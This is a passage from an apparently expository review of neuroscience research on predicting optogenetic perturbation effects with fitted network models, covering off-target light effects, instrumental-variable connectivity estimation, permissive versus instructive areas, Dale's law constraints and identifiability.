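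Two-photon stimulation, which focuses a laser on selected cells, is more precise but still affects their neighbours. The simulation software Cleo represents the focus as an elongated blur, and simulated neurons close to a target respond weakly. Cleo can also delay the light to imitate the time a computer needs to process recordings. In one simulation, a travelling wave of activity triggered light that suppressed the wave around the fibre, but when the light was delayed by 3 milliseconds, it did not suppress the wave effectively when the wave first arrived.

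Cleo omits the gradual loss of opsin response during long stimulation and, in its standard form, the shape of neurons. Shape matters because light on a neuron's axon endings can have a different effect from light on its cell body. Lafferty and Britt (2020), in *Off-Target Influences of Arch-Mediated Axon Terminal Inhibition on Network Activity and Behavior*, studied an opsin used to silence these endings. In brain slices, light reduced the signals that the axons sent when stimulated, as intended, but increased their spontaneous release of transmitter. This made nearby inhibitory neurons more active, which broadly suppressed other inputs. A negative current in a model would reproduce only the intended effect.

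Even a perfectly aimed intervention affects other neurons through the network. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that suppressing a small patch of cortex produced mixed responses in neurons farther away. A recurrent model can represent this spread if its connections are right, so these indirect responses are part of its prediction. Light reaching the wrong cells is a different problem, which the experimenter has to measure separately. *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo* reports that light from an optical fibre evoked strong off-target activity in mouse visual cortex.

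### When light drives many neurons together

Widefield stimulation illuminates a whole patch of tissue. If a downstream neuron then fires, any of the stimulated neurons could have caused it. Lepperød and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated neurons, A, B and C. Light stimulates A and B, but only B connects to C.

Suppose the network is excitable on half of the trials. The light makes A and B each fire with probability 0.8 on those trials and 0.2 on the rest. C fires half the time after B fires and never otherwise. When A fires, the network is probably excitable, so B fires on 68% of those trials. When A does not fire, B fires on only 32%. C therefore fires on 34% of trials when A fires and 16% when it does not. An ordinary comparison would suggest that A raises C's firing rate by 18 percentage points, although A has no effect on C.

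To correct this, the experimenter needs something that changes whether A fires but has no other connection with C. Economists call this an *instrumental variable*. Lepperød and colleagues use the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot easily fire again. If A happens to have fired just before the light, the light cannot make it fire. Call such trials refractory and all others ready. For each kind of trial, let x be the fraction in which A fires during the light, and y the fraction in which C fires afterwards. The estimated effect is

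β = (y_ready − y_refractory) / (x_ready − x_refractory)

In the example, suppose that refractory periods occur at random. C fires on 25% of trials whether or not A is refractory, so the estimated effect of A on C is zero. B fires on 50% of the trials in which it can fire, and C fires on 25% of them. Neither fires when B is refractory, so the estimated effect of B on C is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

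The method fails if refractory periods are not close to random. A neuron is more likely to have fired recently when the whole network is active, and that activity also affects C. The earlier spike might also influence C directly. To reduce these errors, Lepperød and colleagues subtract the same comparison made one time window earlier, a technique called *difference in differences*.

In a simulation of three neurons, ordinary regression and a standard measure of correlated spiking both falsely showed A influencing C. The instrument alone gave nearly the right strength for B's influence on C but a slightly negative estimate for A's. Adding the subtraction brought the estimate for A close to zero. In 480 larger simulated networks, each with five stimulated neurons, the combined method had significantly lower errors for excitatory connections than all the other methods.

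The method's errors grew when strong outside excitation drove the whole network or when light reached more of the neurons. Ordinary regression with the subtraction did better for inhibitory connections. The method also needed about a million light pulses for its estimates to settle, or about 14 hours at the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues had no suitable recordings with known connections to test the method on, so its accuracy in real tissue is unknown.

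If an experimenter can direct light at chosen neurons, the light can serve as an instrumental variable. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes this for fruit flies, whose wiring researchers have mapped. In simulations, the method converged on the true connections, but very slowly because each neuron has many possible targets. Using the wiring map as a starting assumption could make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

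The widefield problem is less serious for a model that predicts only what happens when light silences a whole area, because the prediction is about the area. The problem becomes serious when the experimenter attributes the result to a particular latent variable or group of neurons within the illuminated patch.

### Sudden silencing can disable other areas

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that silencing a brain area can disrupt a behaviour that doesn't normally need that area. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats could still do this when first tested 5 to 10 days after their motor cortex was destroyed. But when a drug temporarily silenced motor cortex in five trained rats, performance dropped sharply. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the movements. In one rat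 that received the drug and later a permanent lesion, only the drug impaired performance.

They found the same contrast in zebra finches. Destroying a brain area called Nif left the birds' songs almost unchanged when they resumed singing two days later. Silencing Nif with a drug made their songs resemble the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect, so the change in song probably didn't come from the drug spreading to HVC, a neighbouring area that controls song and receives excitation from Nif.

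To find out what happened in the first two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. Some early songs were badly degraded, but singing was reliably back to normal by the second day. Larger lesions caused larger changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from the loss of Nif rather than from the electric current used to destroy it.

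A simple chain of neurons shows how this could work. Suppose each neuron fires if its input exceeds 10, and it receives 8 from the previous neuron and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, the chain stops, even though the order of the song is stored entirely in the chain. If each neuron then lowers its threshold to 7, the chain runs again. Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic version in which neurons gradually adjusted to restore their usual activity. The simulation predicted that songs would at first be slower and end early, which is what happened in the birds.

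A brain area is *permissive* if other areas need its activity in order to function but get no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can impair behaviour. When the area is permissive, the impairment is a biological example of the false positive that arises when silencing units removes general excitation. Holding units at their average activity is a gentler alternative, but it is very hard to do in a brain.

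The distinction also affects how to compare a model with an animal. A fitted network with fixed weights cannot adjust its thresholds over hours, so its response to silencing should correspond to the animal's first minutes after silencing, not to recovery from a lesion. If the model leaves out the downstream area that stops working, it may miss the impairment.

Recovery after a lesion does not prove that an area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over its role. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* reports that briefly silencing auditory cortex impaired tone discrimination in mice, although earlier studies had found that permanent lesions did not. Those studies had usually allowed days or longer for recovery. The review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that impairments are often most severe soon after an area is inactivated,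 whether the area was permissive or another area later took over its role.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, designed an experiment to separate the explanations. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence primary visual cortex on a third of trials, which severely impaired detection. Next, they silenced it throughout each daily session for six days. By the first full day, detection had recovered to a level not significantly different from normal. When they returned to silencing it on a third of trials, the impairment came back within a day.

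The mice did not cope with brief silencing in the last stage, although they should have if their recovery had come from a lasting adjustment in some downstream area. Quintana and colleagues therefore argue that visual cortex is instructive and the area mice use by default, but that other areas can replace it when it is unavailable for long periods. The mice also performed about as well in the first fifth of a session of continuous silencing as at the end of the previous one. They should have started each session poorly if the result were due to an adjustment that disappeared overnight.

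This is fairly strong evidence against an adjustment that takes hours, like the one in the finches, but weaker evidence against a rapid one. Sessions lasted about 57 minutes, so the first fifth covers about 11 minutes, and an adjustment within the first few minutes could have gone unnoticed. The silencing was also incomplete. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced average firing by about 76%, so some of the recovery might have come from the remaining activity in visual cortex.

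## Can a network fitted to ordinary recordings predict a perturbation?

Even if light reaches exactly the intended neurons, a fitted network can predict its effect only if the network's connections work like the tissue's. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted several kinds of network to the same recordings, first from simulated circuits and then from mice, and tested them on perturbations left out of the fitting. A generic network reproduced ordinary trials slightly better than a network built to follow known rules of cortical wiring, but it was much worse at predicting perturbations in the simulated circuits and somewhat worse in mice.

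### Two circuits that look alike until light reaches area B

For the simulated test, Sourmpis and colleagues turned their two-area example into circuits of spiking neurons. Each circuit has two areas, A and B, each with 200 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons. Connections between the areas run only from A to B in the feedforward circuit and in both directions in the feedback circuit.

The two circuits had the same training targets. On about half of the trials, both areas respond to a stimulus with a short burst of activity, which starts after 4 milliseconds in A and 12 in B. On the other trials, both stay at their baseline. Each neuron has nearly the same average activity as its counterpart in the other circuit. Without light, the trial-averaged activity of the two circuits differs by less than 0.51 spikes per second at every moment.

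A trial counts as a hit if area A fires at more than 8 spikes per second on average. This definition leaves out area B because otherwise silencing B would automatically eliminate every hit. Silencing B does not change the hit rate of the feedforward circuit and lowers that of the feedback circuit by only 3 percentage points. Activating B distinguishes the two circuits more clearly, because activity in A then rises early only if B sends connections to A.

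### Fitting a generic and a constrained network

The generic network has one sigmoid unit for each neuron in the circuit. Any unit can connect to any other, and a single unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. Sourmpis and colleagues chose this design because it is probably the most common one for networks fitted to recordings. Their constrained network has the same number of units but adds four features:

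- Each unit produces spikes. Its voltage leaks away over time and rises with excitatory input, and the unit is likely to fire when the voltage nears a threshold.
- Each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory in all its connections, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory units connect only to units in their own area.
- The fitting procedure penalises connections between areas, so that few of them survive.

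The procedure enforces Dale's law by storing each weight as a strength and a fixed sign, and resetting any strength that becomes negative to zero. Spikes make fitting harder because a small change in a weight usually has no effect but occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. The procedure therefore replaces the true derivative of a spike with a smoother approximation.

Both kinds of network learned from 1,000 recorded trials, and the researchers kept another 1,000 for testing. The fitting procedure minimises two main errors. One compares the average activity of each neuron j at each time t with the recorded average:

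L_neuron = Σ_j Σ_t [ā_j(t) − ā_j^rec(t)]²

The other compares single trials. Let P_k(t) list the average activity of each area on the model's trial k. The procedure pairs every simulated trial with a different recorded trial, choosing the pairing π that gives the smallest total difference:

L_trial = min_π Σ_k Σ_t |P_k(t) − P_π(k)^rec(t)|²

Suppose an area's activity is 10 on one recorded trial and zero on another. A model that produces 5 on both trials has the right average, so its first error is zero, but its second error is 25 + 25 = 50. A model that produces zero and then 10 has no error of either kind, because the order of the trials doesn't matter. Without the second error, a network could match every neuron's average and never produce a clear hit or miss. Another term in the fitting penalises unnecessarily large weights.

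The researchers gave neither network any information about whether B connects back to A. They adjusted only the recurrent weights and copied the remaining parameters from the circuit that produced the recordings. After fitting, they activated or silenced B by injecting current into its excitatory or inhibitory units. They increased the current until it affected the constrained network, then compared each fitted network with its circuit without changing the weights.

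### The better fit gives the worse prediction

On ordinary test trials, L_trial was 0.16 for the generic network fitted to the feedforward circuit and 0.19 for the constrained one. With the light on, it rose to 1.15 for the generic network but to only 0.25 for the constrained one. The ranking reversed in the same way for the networks fitted to the feedback circuit.

The generic networks were also much worse at predicting changes in hit rate. The gap between the true and predicted changes, averaged over both circuits and over activation and silencing, was 48.5 percentage points for the generic networks and 7 for the constrained ones. When the researchers silenced B, every trial in the generic networks became a hit, while the true hit rate stayed at about 50%.

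A forecast that silencing B changes nothing would have been off by 0 points for one circuit and 3 for the other. So for silencing, this test mainly checks that a model doesn't predict a large effect where there is little or none. The 7% average also includes activation, so we cannot compare it directly with these two figures. Sourmpis and colleagues do not report how well a no-change forecast would have done overall.

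The simulated test also favours the constrained network in one respect, because the simulated circuits satisfy its constraints by construction. They consist of spiking neurons that obey Dale's law and have only local inhibition. The result shows that correct constraints can fix an otherwise wrong prediction. The mouse data can address whether the same constraints are correct enough for a brain.

### Why signs and local inhibition matter most

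Sourmpis and colleagues tested which features mattered by removing them from the constrained network one at a time and refitting it each time. The table gives L_trial for area A on test trials, with 95% confidence intervals for the trials with light on B. They count an L_trial above 0.5 as a major failure.

| Network | Feedforward, no light | Feedforward, light | Feedback, no light | Feedback, light |
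|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |
| Without the single-trial error | 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.44 ± 0.09 |
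| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |

Removing Dale's law or local inhibition from the network barely changed its fit to ordinary trials, but it caused major failures in predicting responses to light stimulation in both circuits. Sourmpis and colleagues attribute these failures to the direct effect of the stimulated cells on their targets. This effect always has the right sign and stays in the right area in the network with both constraints, but it is often wrong in the other networks.

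A small example shows how such an error can stay hidden. Suppose B has one excitatory and one inhibitory unit, both with an activity of 1 on hit trials and 0 on other trials, and B gives A an input of 0.5 on hit trials. The recordings then show only that the two weights from B to A add up to 0.5. In the true circuit, the excitatory unit has a weight of 0.5 and the inhibitory unit has no connection to A. A generic network could fit the recordings equally well with a weight of −0.5 from the excitatory unit and 1 from the inhibitory unit.

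The light silences B by raising the inhibitory unit's activity to 2, which suppresses the excitatory unit to zero. The input to A falls to zero in the true circuit but rises to 2 in the generic network, four times its normal value. Something similar may have turned every trial into a hit in the generic networks. Dale's law rules out the generic network's weights, but it still allows a weight of 1 from the excitatory unit and −0.5 from the inhibitory unit. A's input would then be −1 when the light is on. In the networks without local inhibition, activity in A wrongly fell below its baseline in this way when the light silenced B. If inhibition is local, the inhibitory unit's weight to A must be zero, and only the correct solution remains.

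The other features had less consistent effects. The sparsity penalty seemed to help only in the feedforward circuit, where the connections from B to A are absent. Without the penalty, A showed a false early response to light on B, but the error of 1.37 varied so much between fits that its confidence interval includes zero.

Removing spikes made the prediction slightly better in one circuit and worse in the other, with no significant difference overall. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest this is because the light acts on one cell type throughout an area for a sustained period, so the exact timing of spikes hardly matters. They expect spikes to matter more for briefer, precisely timed stimulation but haven't tested this. In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer objected that no figure supported the original claim that spikes gave an advantage. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed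 that spikes had not improved the predictions significantly and rewrote the passage.

The networks fitted without the single-trial error had the worst fit to ordinary trials, with about twice the error of the generic networks, but they predicted the perturbed trials much better. Fit to ordinary trials was therefore a poor guide for choosing among these networks.

From these comparisons, Sourmpis and colleagues conclude that a biological constraint helps when it describes how the perturbation acts on the circuit and does not make the network much harder to fit. If the perturbation is light aimed at a cell type, the network needs connections with the right signs and inhibition with the right range. Spikes and sparsity also appeared to help distinguish the feedforward circuit from the feedback circuit by the early response in A, but the researchers describe this evidence as subtle.

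### Six areas of mouse cortex

Esmaeili, Tamura and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*, studied how mice turn a touch on a whisker into a delayed lick. After the touch, the mice had to wait one second for a sound before licking a spout for water. Half of the trials had no touch, and licking after the sound in those trials led to a time-out. The experimenters recorded 6,182 units from 12 areas in 18 mice. They also used light to silence one area at a time, during the touch, the delay or the response.

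Sourmpis and colleagues modelled six of these areas: primary and secondary whisker sensory cortex, primary and secondary whisker motor cortex, anterior lateral motor cortex, and the motor cortex for the tongue and jaw. They matched 250 model neurons in each area to recorded ones, 1,500 in all, and classified each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory by the shape of its spikes. No session contained all of these neurons, so the model combines neurons from many sessions.

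A weighted sum of the excitatory activity drives the model's jaw. The researchers used a classifier trained on the jaw movements of real mice to decide whether the model had licked. It identified the mice's licks correctly 94% of the time. They then silenced each area of the model in the three time windows and compared the resulting change in the probability of licking with that in mice.

The generic network again fitted ordinary test trials better, with an L_trial of 0.62 against 0.76, though the confidence intervals overlap. Under perturbation, its average error was 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the constrained network (p = 0.014). Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement. This advantage is much smaller than in the simulated circuits, but those circuits were built to satisfy the constraints.

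The 16% figure is hard to judge without a baseline, and Sourmpis and colleagues do not report one. A forecast that light never changes licking would have an error equal to the average size of the true changes. That forecast would beat the constrained network if silencing an area changed the probability of licking by 15 points on average, but would do much worse than the network if the average change were 40 points.

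The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing primary whisker sensory cortex, anterior lateral motor cortex and the tongue and jaw area, so it does more than predict no change. But it underestimated the effects of silencing secondary whisker sensory cortex and both whisker motor areas. This gap is important because Esmaeili and colleagues suggest that secondary whisker motor cortex connects the processing of the touch to the planning of the lick. The model supports a causal chain from primary whisker sensory cortex to anterior lateral motor cortex and the tongue and jaw area, but it is least reliable about the areas that may link them.

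The researchers compared three to six fits of each kind of network, and their significance test treats these fits as the sample. The p-value therefore shows that the difference is unlikely to come from the random starting weights, but not that it would hold in another group of mice. The researchers also tuned the light strength to their own model, which may have slightly favoured the constrained network.

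Because the experimenters recorded only behaviour during the silencing, a model could also get the rate of licking right for the wrong reasons.

A second eLife reviewer suggested adding perturbed trials to the training data, which might make some of the biological constraints unnecessary. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve predictions, but said there were too few such trials for each area. They also argued that researchers must always keep some perturbations out of the training data to measure whether a model generalises to new ones. Both points seem right, since using all the data should give the best forecast for a particular mouse, but testing whether a constraint is useful requires holding back the relevant perturbations.

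### Separate variables for excitation and inhibition

A model does not need one unit per neuron to benefit from knowing the cell types. Jha, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the effects of neural perturbations using cell-type dynamical systems*, extended a simpler kind of model, the linear dynamical system. In the standard version, a few latent variables x change according to

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + noise

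where A is a table of fixed weights, and each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the latent variables. One latent variable can contribute to both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so the model has no variable that stands for one cell type alone. An experimenter who wants to simulate light on inhibitory neurons has nothing suitable to push. Jha and colleagues gave each cell type its own latent variables and placed biological constraints on the weights.

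The model was fitted to ordinary recordings from rats making decisions about sounds. The recordings came from the frontal orienting fields, an area of cortex, and the anterior dorsal striatum, a deeper structure. The model accurately predicted how the rats' choices changed under several perturbations, including silencing either region early or late in the decision and silencing the projection from the cortical area to the striatum. The standard model did not account for these effects.

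This is useful support for Sourmpis and colleagues because it comes from another species, another task and a very different model. It also perturbs a single pathway, whose effect cannot be tested by silencing whole areas. As in the mouse study, however, the comparison concerned behaviour.

### Knowing which connections exist

Dale's law gives the sign of a neuron's connections but not their targets, while a wiring diagram often shows which neurons connect without the sign or strength of each connection. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests how much such a diagram helps. It uses a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes, so the true circuit is known exactly.

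The researchers modelled a part of the circuit that has 36 units in three groups. Eight early visual units receive signals from the eyes, 24 late visual units combine the early units' activity, and four command units control swimming and turning. The researchers simulated four combinations of movement in front of the two eyes. They used three for fitting and ordinary testing, and held back the fourth to test whether a model could handle a new stimulus.

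A language model wrote and revised the models as computer code. A search program trained each version, scored its forecasts of activity under the familiar stimuli, and selected promising versions for further revision, up to a limit of 500. One search could use any design. The other also received information about the circuit's structure, including a table of which early units connect to which late units, but not the signs or strengths of those connections.

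On the familiar stimuli, the best models from both searches were almost perfect, with average errors of 0.00005 and 0.00001 on an activity scale from 0 to 1. On the new stimulus, the error was 0.14 for the unrestricted model and 0.00027 for the structured one.

Lueckmann and colleagues then compared the models' connections with those of the true circuit. For each pair of units, they calculated how much a small change in unit j at one moment changes unit i at the next:

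J_ij = ∂a_i(t + 1) / ∂a_j(t)

They averaged this over 11 states, in each of which all units were equally active. The total mismatch with the true circuit was 8.33 for the unrestricted model and 0.26 for the structured one. The unrestricted model largely missed the connections from early to late visual units and relied instead on connections among the late units, which don't exist in the true circuit. Activity changes little from one millisecond to the next, so the late units' recent activity was probably an easy way to predict their next values. The structured model recovered the right pattern of excitation and inhibition, although the researchers had not supplied it.

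They also tested perturbations by switching on one unit at a time, or all of them together, and letting each model run for 256 milliseconds without visual input. When the fish was at rest, the average error was 0.27 for the unrestricted model and 0.04 for the structured one, and the figures were similar during swimming. When all units started fully active, the unrestricted model oscillated, while activity in the true circuit decayed.

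Comparing only the best model from each search somewhat exaggerates how much the structural information helps with new stimuli. Among the 50 highest-scoring models from each search, the median error on the new stimulus was 0.0083 without the structural information and 0.0003 with it, a ratio of about 28, compared with about 500 for the two best models. The median mismatch in connections was 7.58 without the information and 0.34 with it, so models fitted without it generally failed to recover the wiring.

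Besides a table of connections, the researchers also gave the search other structural information: which group each unit belonged to, which visual signal drives each early unit, that swimming changes how the early units respond, and that the late units do not depend on their own past. Their results therefore don't show that a table of connections would have been enough by itself. The simulation was also much easier to model than a brain, because the models received the activity of all 36 units and the exact signals from the eyes, without measurement noise.

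When the researchers set the visual input to zero, even the true circuit forecast activity worse than a rule that repeats the last observed value. Without input, the true circuit's activity decays to rest, but the recorded activity continued because the stripes kept moving. An analyst who ranked models by their forecasts from past activity alone would have rejected the correct mechanism.

### Forecasting after a neuron falls silent

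Knowing most of the connections did not help every type of model. *BrainDyn* (Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasting networks only on ordinary activity from simulations of 1,000 circuits, each with 100 spiking neurons and 400 connections. The circuits shared a wiring diagram, with about 10% of the connections changed at random in each. The study then tested the networks on simulations with one neuron silenced for 240 to 400 milliseconds.

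BrainDyn learns a separate transformation for the signals on each connection and adjusts it to recent activity. Its mean squared error over the next 80 milliseconds was 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the best competing method. A version that used the same diagram without these transformations had an error of 0.89. Two other methods that work on a graph of connections had errors of about 1.18 and 1.19.

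This test is easier than the one Sourmpis and colleagues ran, because BrainDyn had to continue a pattern of activity that was already disturbed, not predict from the intervention alone how the disturbance would begin. Each forecast started from 320 milliseconds of activity, and about the last 30 already showed the perturbed circuit. BrainDyn was not given the identity of the silenced neuron, and the silencing was not applied inside the model.

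The error also covers all 100 neurons, and the silencing may have affected most of them only slightly. Viswanath and colleagues do not give the error for matching periods without silencing, so we cannot tell how much of BrainDyn's advantage comes from predicting the effect of the silencing and how much from forecasting ordinary activity well.

For forecasts starting about a third of a second later, BrainDyn's error was 1.02 and the next best method's was 1.05. The researchers scaled each neuron's activity to a variance of 1 in the training data, so always forecasting the average would give an error of about 1 on similar data. Forecasts this far ahead were probably of little use for planning an experiment.

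### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

If a fitted network responds to perturbations as the tissue does, experimenters can use it to choose their targets. Sourmpis and colleagues worked out how to do this for brief, weak stimulation of a few neurons. Let Y be the total jaw movement on a trial, and let u_i(t) be the input current to neuron i at time t. The gradient dY/du_i(t) is the change in Y per unit of extra current to that neuron at that moment. If the light adds small currents Δu_i(t), the total change is approximately

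ΔY ≈ Σ_i,t [dY/du_i(t)] Δu_i(t)

where the sum covers the stimulated neurons and times. For example, if 20 neurons each have a gradient of 2 at one moment and the light adds a current of 0.01 to each, the movement should increase by about 20 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.4. The approximation holds only for small currents, because a larger current can change the gradients themselves.

One backward pass through a simulated trial gives the gradients for every neuron at every moment in a fitted network. An experimenter working with an animal would have to average dozens of trials for each group of neurons and each time window.

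The researchers first checked the formula within a single model. In each 100-millisecond window, they stimulated the 20 neurons with the highest gradients and reran the trial with the same random numbers. This increased the jaw's movement, while stimulating the 20 neurons with the lowest gradients reduced it. Randomly chosen neurons served as a control. The method also worked in a spiking network, where exact gradients don't exist and the smoother approximation has to replace them.

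In the test described in the first section, stimulation changed the jaw movement of a network standing in for the mouse. The researchers also chose which neurons to stimulate based on that network's current activity. Before the experiment, they stored many trials from the fitted network, together with their gradients. During each trial, they recorded the stand-in network's activity until 100 milliseconds before the decision period, found the stored trial with the most similar spikes, and stimulated the neurons with the highest gradients on that stored trial. As a control, they stimulated 40 neurons with gradients close to zero.

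The stand-in was itself a constrained network trained on the mouse data, so it followed the same wiring rules as the network that chose the targets. A real mouse's brain might not follow those rules, and the differences might matter. The mouse test doesn't resolve this, because a model can predict the effect of silencing a whole area without having accurate gradients for its individual neurons. In the three areas whose influence the model underestimated, the gradients may well be too small.

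A less favourable result from a simulated experiment suggests that the pattern of stimulation matters. In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, Zhang (2025) used a 200-unit network trained on a delayed decision task as the system under study. Zhang then trained other networks of the same size, called twins, to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of each of its units. All the twins did so almost perfectly, but their connections differed substantially from the original's. When the original and a twin received the same pattern of stimulation, their activity diverged drastically.

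The twins did agree on one part of the wiring. Fitting small latent circuits, like those of Langdon and Engel, revealed the same low-rank connections in all the networks, and stimulation patterns aligned with these connections had highly consistent effects. So when stimulating chosen neurons, it may be safer to push along the axes of a latent circuit than to select neurons by the gradients of one fitted network, because those gradients can depend on connections that the recordings leave undetermined. Adding cell-type constraints might reduce the disagreement between twins, but Zhang does not report testing this.

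## Why do equally good models disagree when perturbed, and what data decide between them?

Many different sets of connections could produce the same recordings, so fitting the recordings more closely would not have made Zhang's twin networks agree under stimulation. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Recordings made during stimulation may make a connection strength identifiable when ordinary recordings do not.

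Biological constraints, such as a fixed sign for each neuron's connections, exclude some of the competing models in advance. To exclude more, an experimenter needs data that the remaining models predict differently. Passive recordings, made without stimulation, can lack such data because an input is never active, activity never reaches some states, or some neurons go unrecorded.

### An input that never acts

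Consider a single latent variable x that changes according to

dx/dt = −x³ + x + bu

Here u is an input the experimenter controls, and the gain b sets how strongly it acts. Without input, x settles at −1 or 1, and zero is an unstable point between them. The two resting values are like wells in a landscape, and x is like a ball that rolls into one of them.

Suppose b is 1 in one system and 3 in another. When u is zero, bu is also zero and the two equations are identical, so no passive recording, however long, can distinguish the systems.

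Suppose both systems start in the left well and u is held at 0.2. With b = 1, x moves from −1 to about −0.88 and stops, then returns to −1 when the input ends. With b = 3, x crosses zero after about 3.2 units of time, continues to 1.22, and settles at 1 when the input ends.

The difference comes from a threshold. Between −1 and zero, −x³ + x is negative and pulls x back to the left. This pull is strongest at about x = −0.58, where it equals −0.385. If bu exceeds 0.385, the input outweighs the pull throughout this range, and the left well disappears. An input of 0.2 crosses this threshold in the second system, where bu = 0.6, but not in the first, where bu = 0.2.

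In *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around this kind of equation. Their subject is large models that learn from many people's brain recordings and then adapt to a new person using a little extra data. They say such a model has *perturbational validity* if, after adapting, it still predicts the distribution of future trajectories from the current state and a controlled input.

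They simulated 80 two-well systems with different well shapes and input gains. They trained two identical neural networks on 60 of these systems, one on runs without input and the other on runs with random pulses. For each of the remaining 20 systems, they kept the networks' weights fixed and adjusted only three numbers describing that system.

In one system examined closely, the passively trained network predicted almost the same motion with and without the input. It still correctly predicted that a test pulse would move the system to the other well, but it predicted the crossing later than it actually occurred. It also predicted many crossings for pulses that were too weak to cause them. An experimenter who checked only whether the one test pulse caused a crossing would have counted the prediction as a success.

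With two or three measurements per system, the pulse-trained network recovered two wells in 18 of the 20 new systems, while a cubic equation fitted from scratch recovered them in none. With eight measurements, the cubic equation predicted the motion more accurately than the network. Pulses during training therefore reduced the data needed from each new system but were not essential, because the measurements from each new system also included some made under input. The test was easy in other respects, because each measurement gave the exact state and rate of change, and the cubic equation had the correct form.

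### States that the recordings never reach

Suppose an experimenter records the same system only while x fluctuates slightly around −1. Near that point, the true equation is close to a straight line:

dx/dt = −2(x + 1)

At x = −0.95, the true rate of change is −0.093 and the line gives −0.1. The linear model fits the recording closely, but it has only one well. If the experimenter moves x to 0.2, the true system continues to 1, while the linear model returns to −1. A longer recording of the same fluctuations would improve the estimates near −1 but would not reveal the other well. A more flexible model would not help either, because the data don't determine its behaviour far from −1.

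Pulses help both by revealing the input's effect and by pushing activity into states it would otherwise rarely reach. García Alanis and colleagues separated these benefits by training two more networks, one on states reached in pulsed runs but with the input set to zero, and the other on varied inputs but only at states from passive runs. With two measurements from each new system, the average error in the predicted motion was 3.12 for the network trained on the extra states and 1.61 for the network trained on varied inputs. The network trained on varied inputs had the lower error in all five repetitions.

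Training on varied inputs gave no such advantage in recovering the shape the wells have without input, which makes sense because that shape doesn't depend on the gain. The network trained on both the extra states and the inputs did best on every measure.

### Neurons outside the recording

Even an experimenter who stimulates the tissue records only some of its neurons. Suppose a recorded neuron r stays near 0.96 or −0.96 between pulses. It might hold the memory through its own feedback, like the average κ in the hand-built network, or follow an unrecorded neuron that holds it. Small fluctuations in r fade at a rate of about 0.83/τ in the first case and 1/τ in the second, a difference that noise could easily hide. A large enough push would distinguish the two cases, as it would for κ, but a passive recording contains no such push. A model that contains only r has to produce the memory through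 r's own feedback, so in the second case it will have two attractors that the recorded neuron doesn't have.

Qian and colleagues (2024) found that a network fitted to only some of a circuit's neurons can acquire spurious attractors, even when its units follow the same equations as the circuit's neurons (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*).

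Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *CORNN*, which introduces a fast method for fitting recurrent networks to recordings. They simulated a network of 5,000 units that produced a response after a set time, then fitted a second network to the activity of only 500 units. The fitted network also used a different form of rate equation and slightly wrong time constants. They then briefly disturbed the original network with an input absent from the training trials. The fitted network reproduced the response of the recorded units, although its connections matched the true ones poorly.

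This shows that a model can predict some perturbations without the right wiring. The disturbance in the example was small, and activity returned to its usual course afterward, so the test might not have exposed an extra attractor elsewhere. *CORNN* cautions that any claim about attractors in real tissue needs a perturbation experiment.

How many neurons are enough depends on how slowly the latent variable changes. Dinc and colleagues, in their 2025 work on latent computing, analysed a simple two-attractor network in which an experimenter records N_obs of the units. When that is a small part of the network, the error in the estimated dynamics grows in proportion to

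τ_latent / √N_obs

where τ_latent is the time scale of the latent variable.

We can see why from the equation for κ in a low-rank network. Near κ = 0, it becomes

τ dκ/dt = (o − 1)κ

where o is the overlap between the embedding and encoding weights, the average of m_i n_i. For a latent variable to change over one second in a network whose units have a time constant of one millisecond, o must be about 1.001. The feedback then exceeds the leak by only one part in a thousand. If the products vary by about 1 from unit to unit, an average over a million sampled units has a random error of about 0.001, as large as the excess itself. For a latent variable that changes over 10 milliseconds, o is 1.1, and a sample of 1,000 units gives an error of about a third of the excess.

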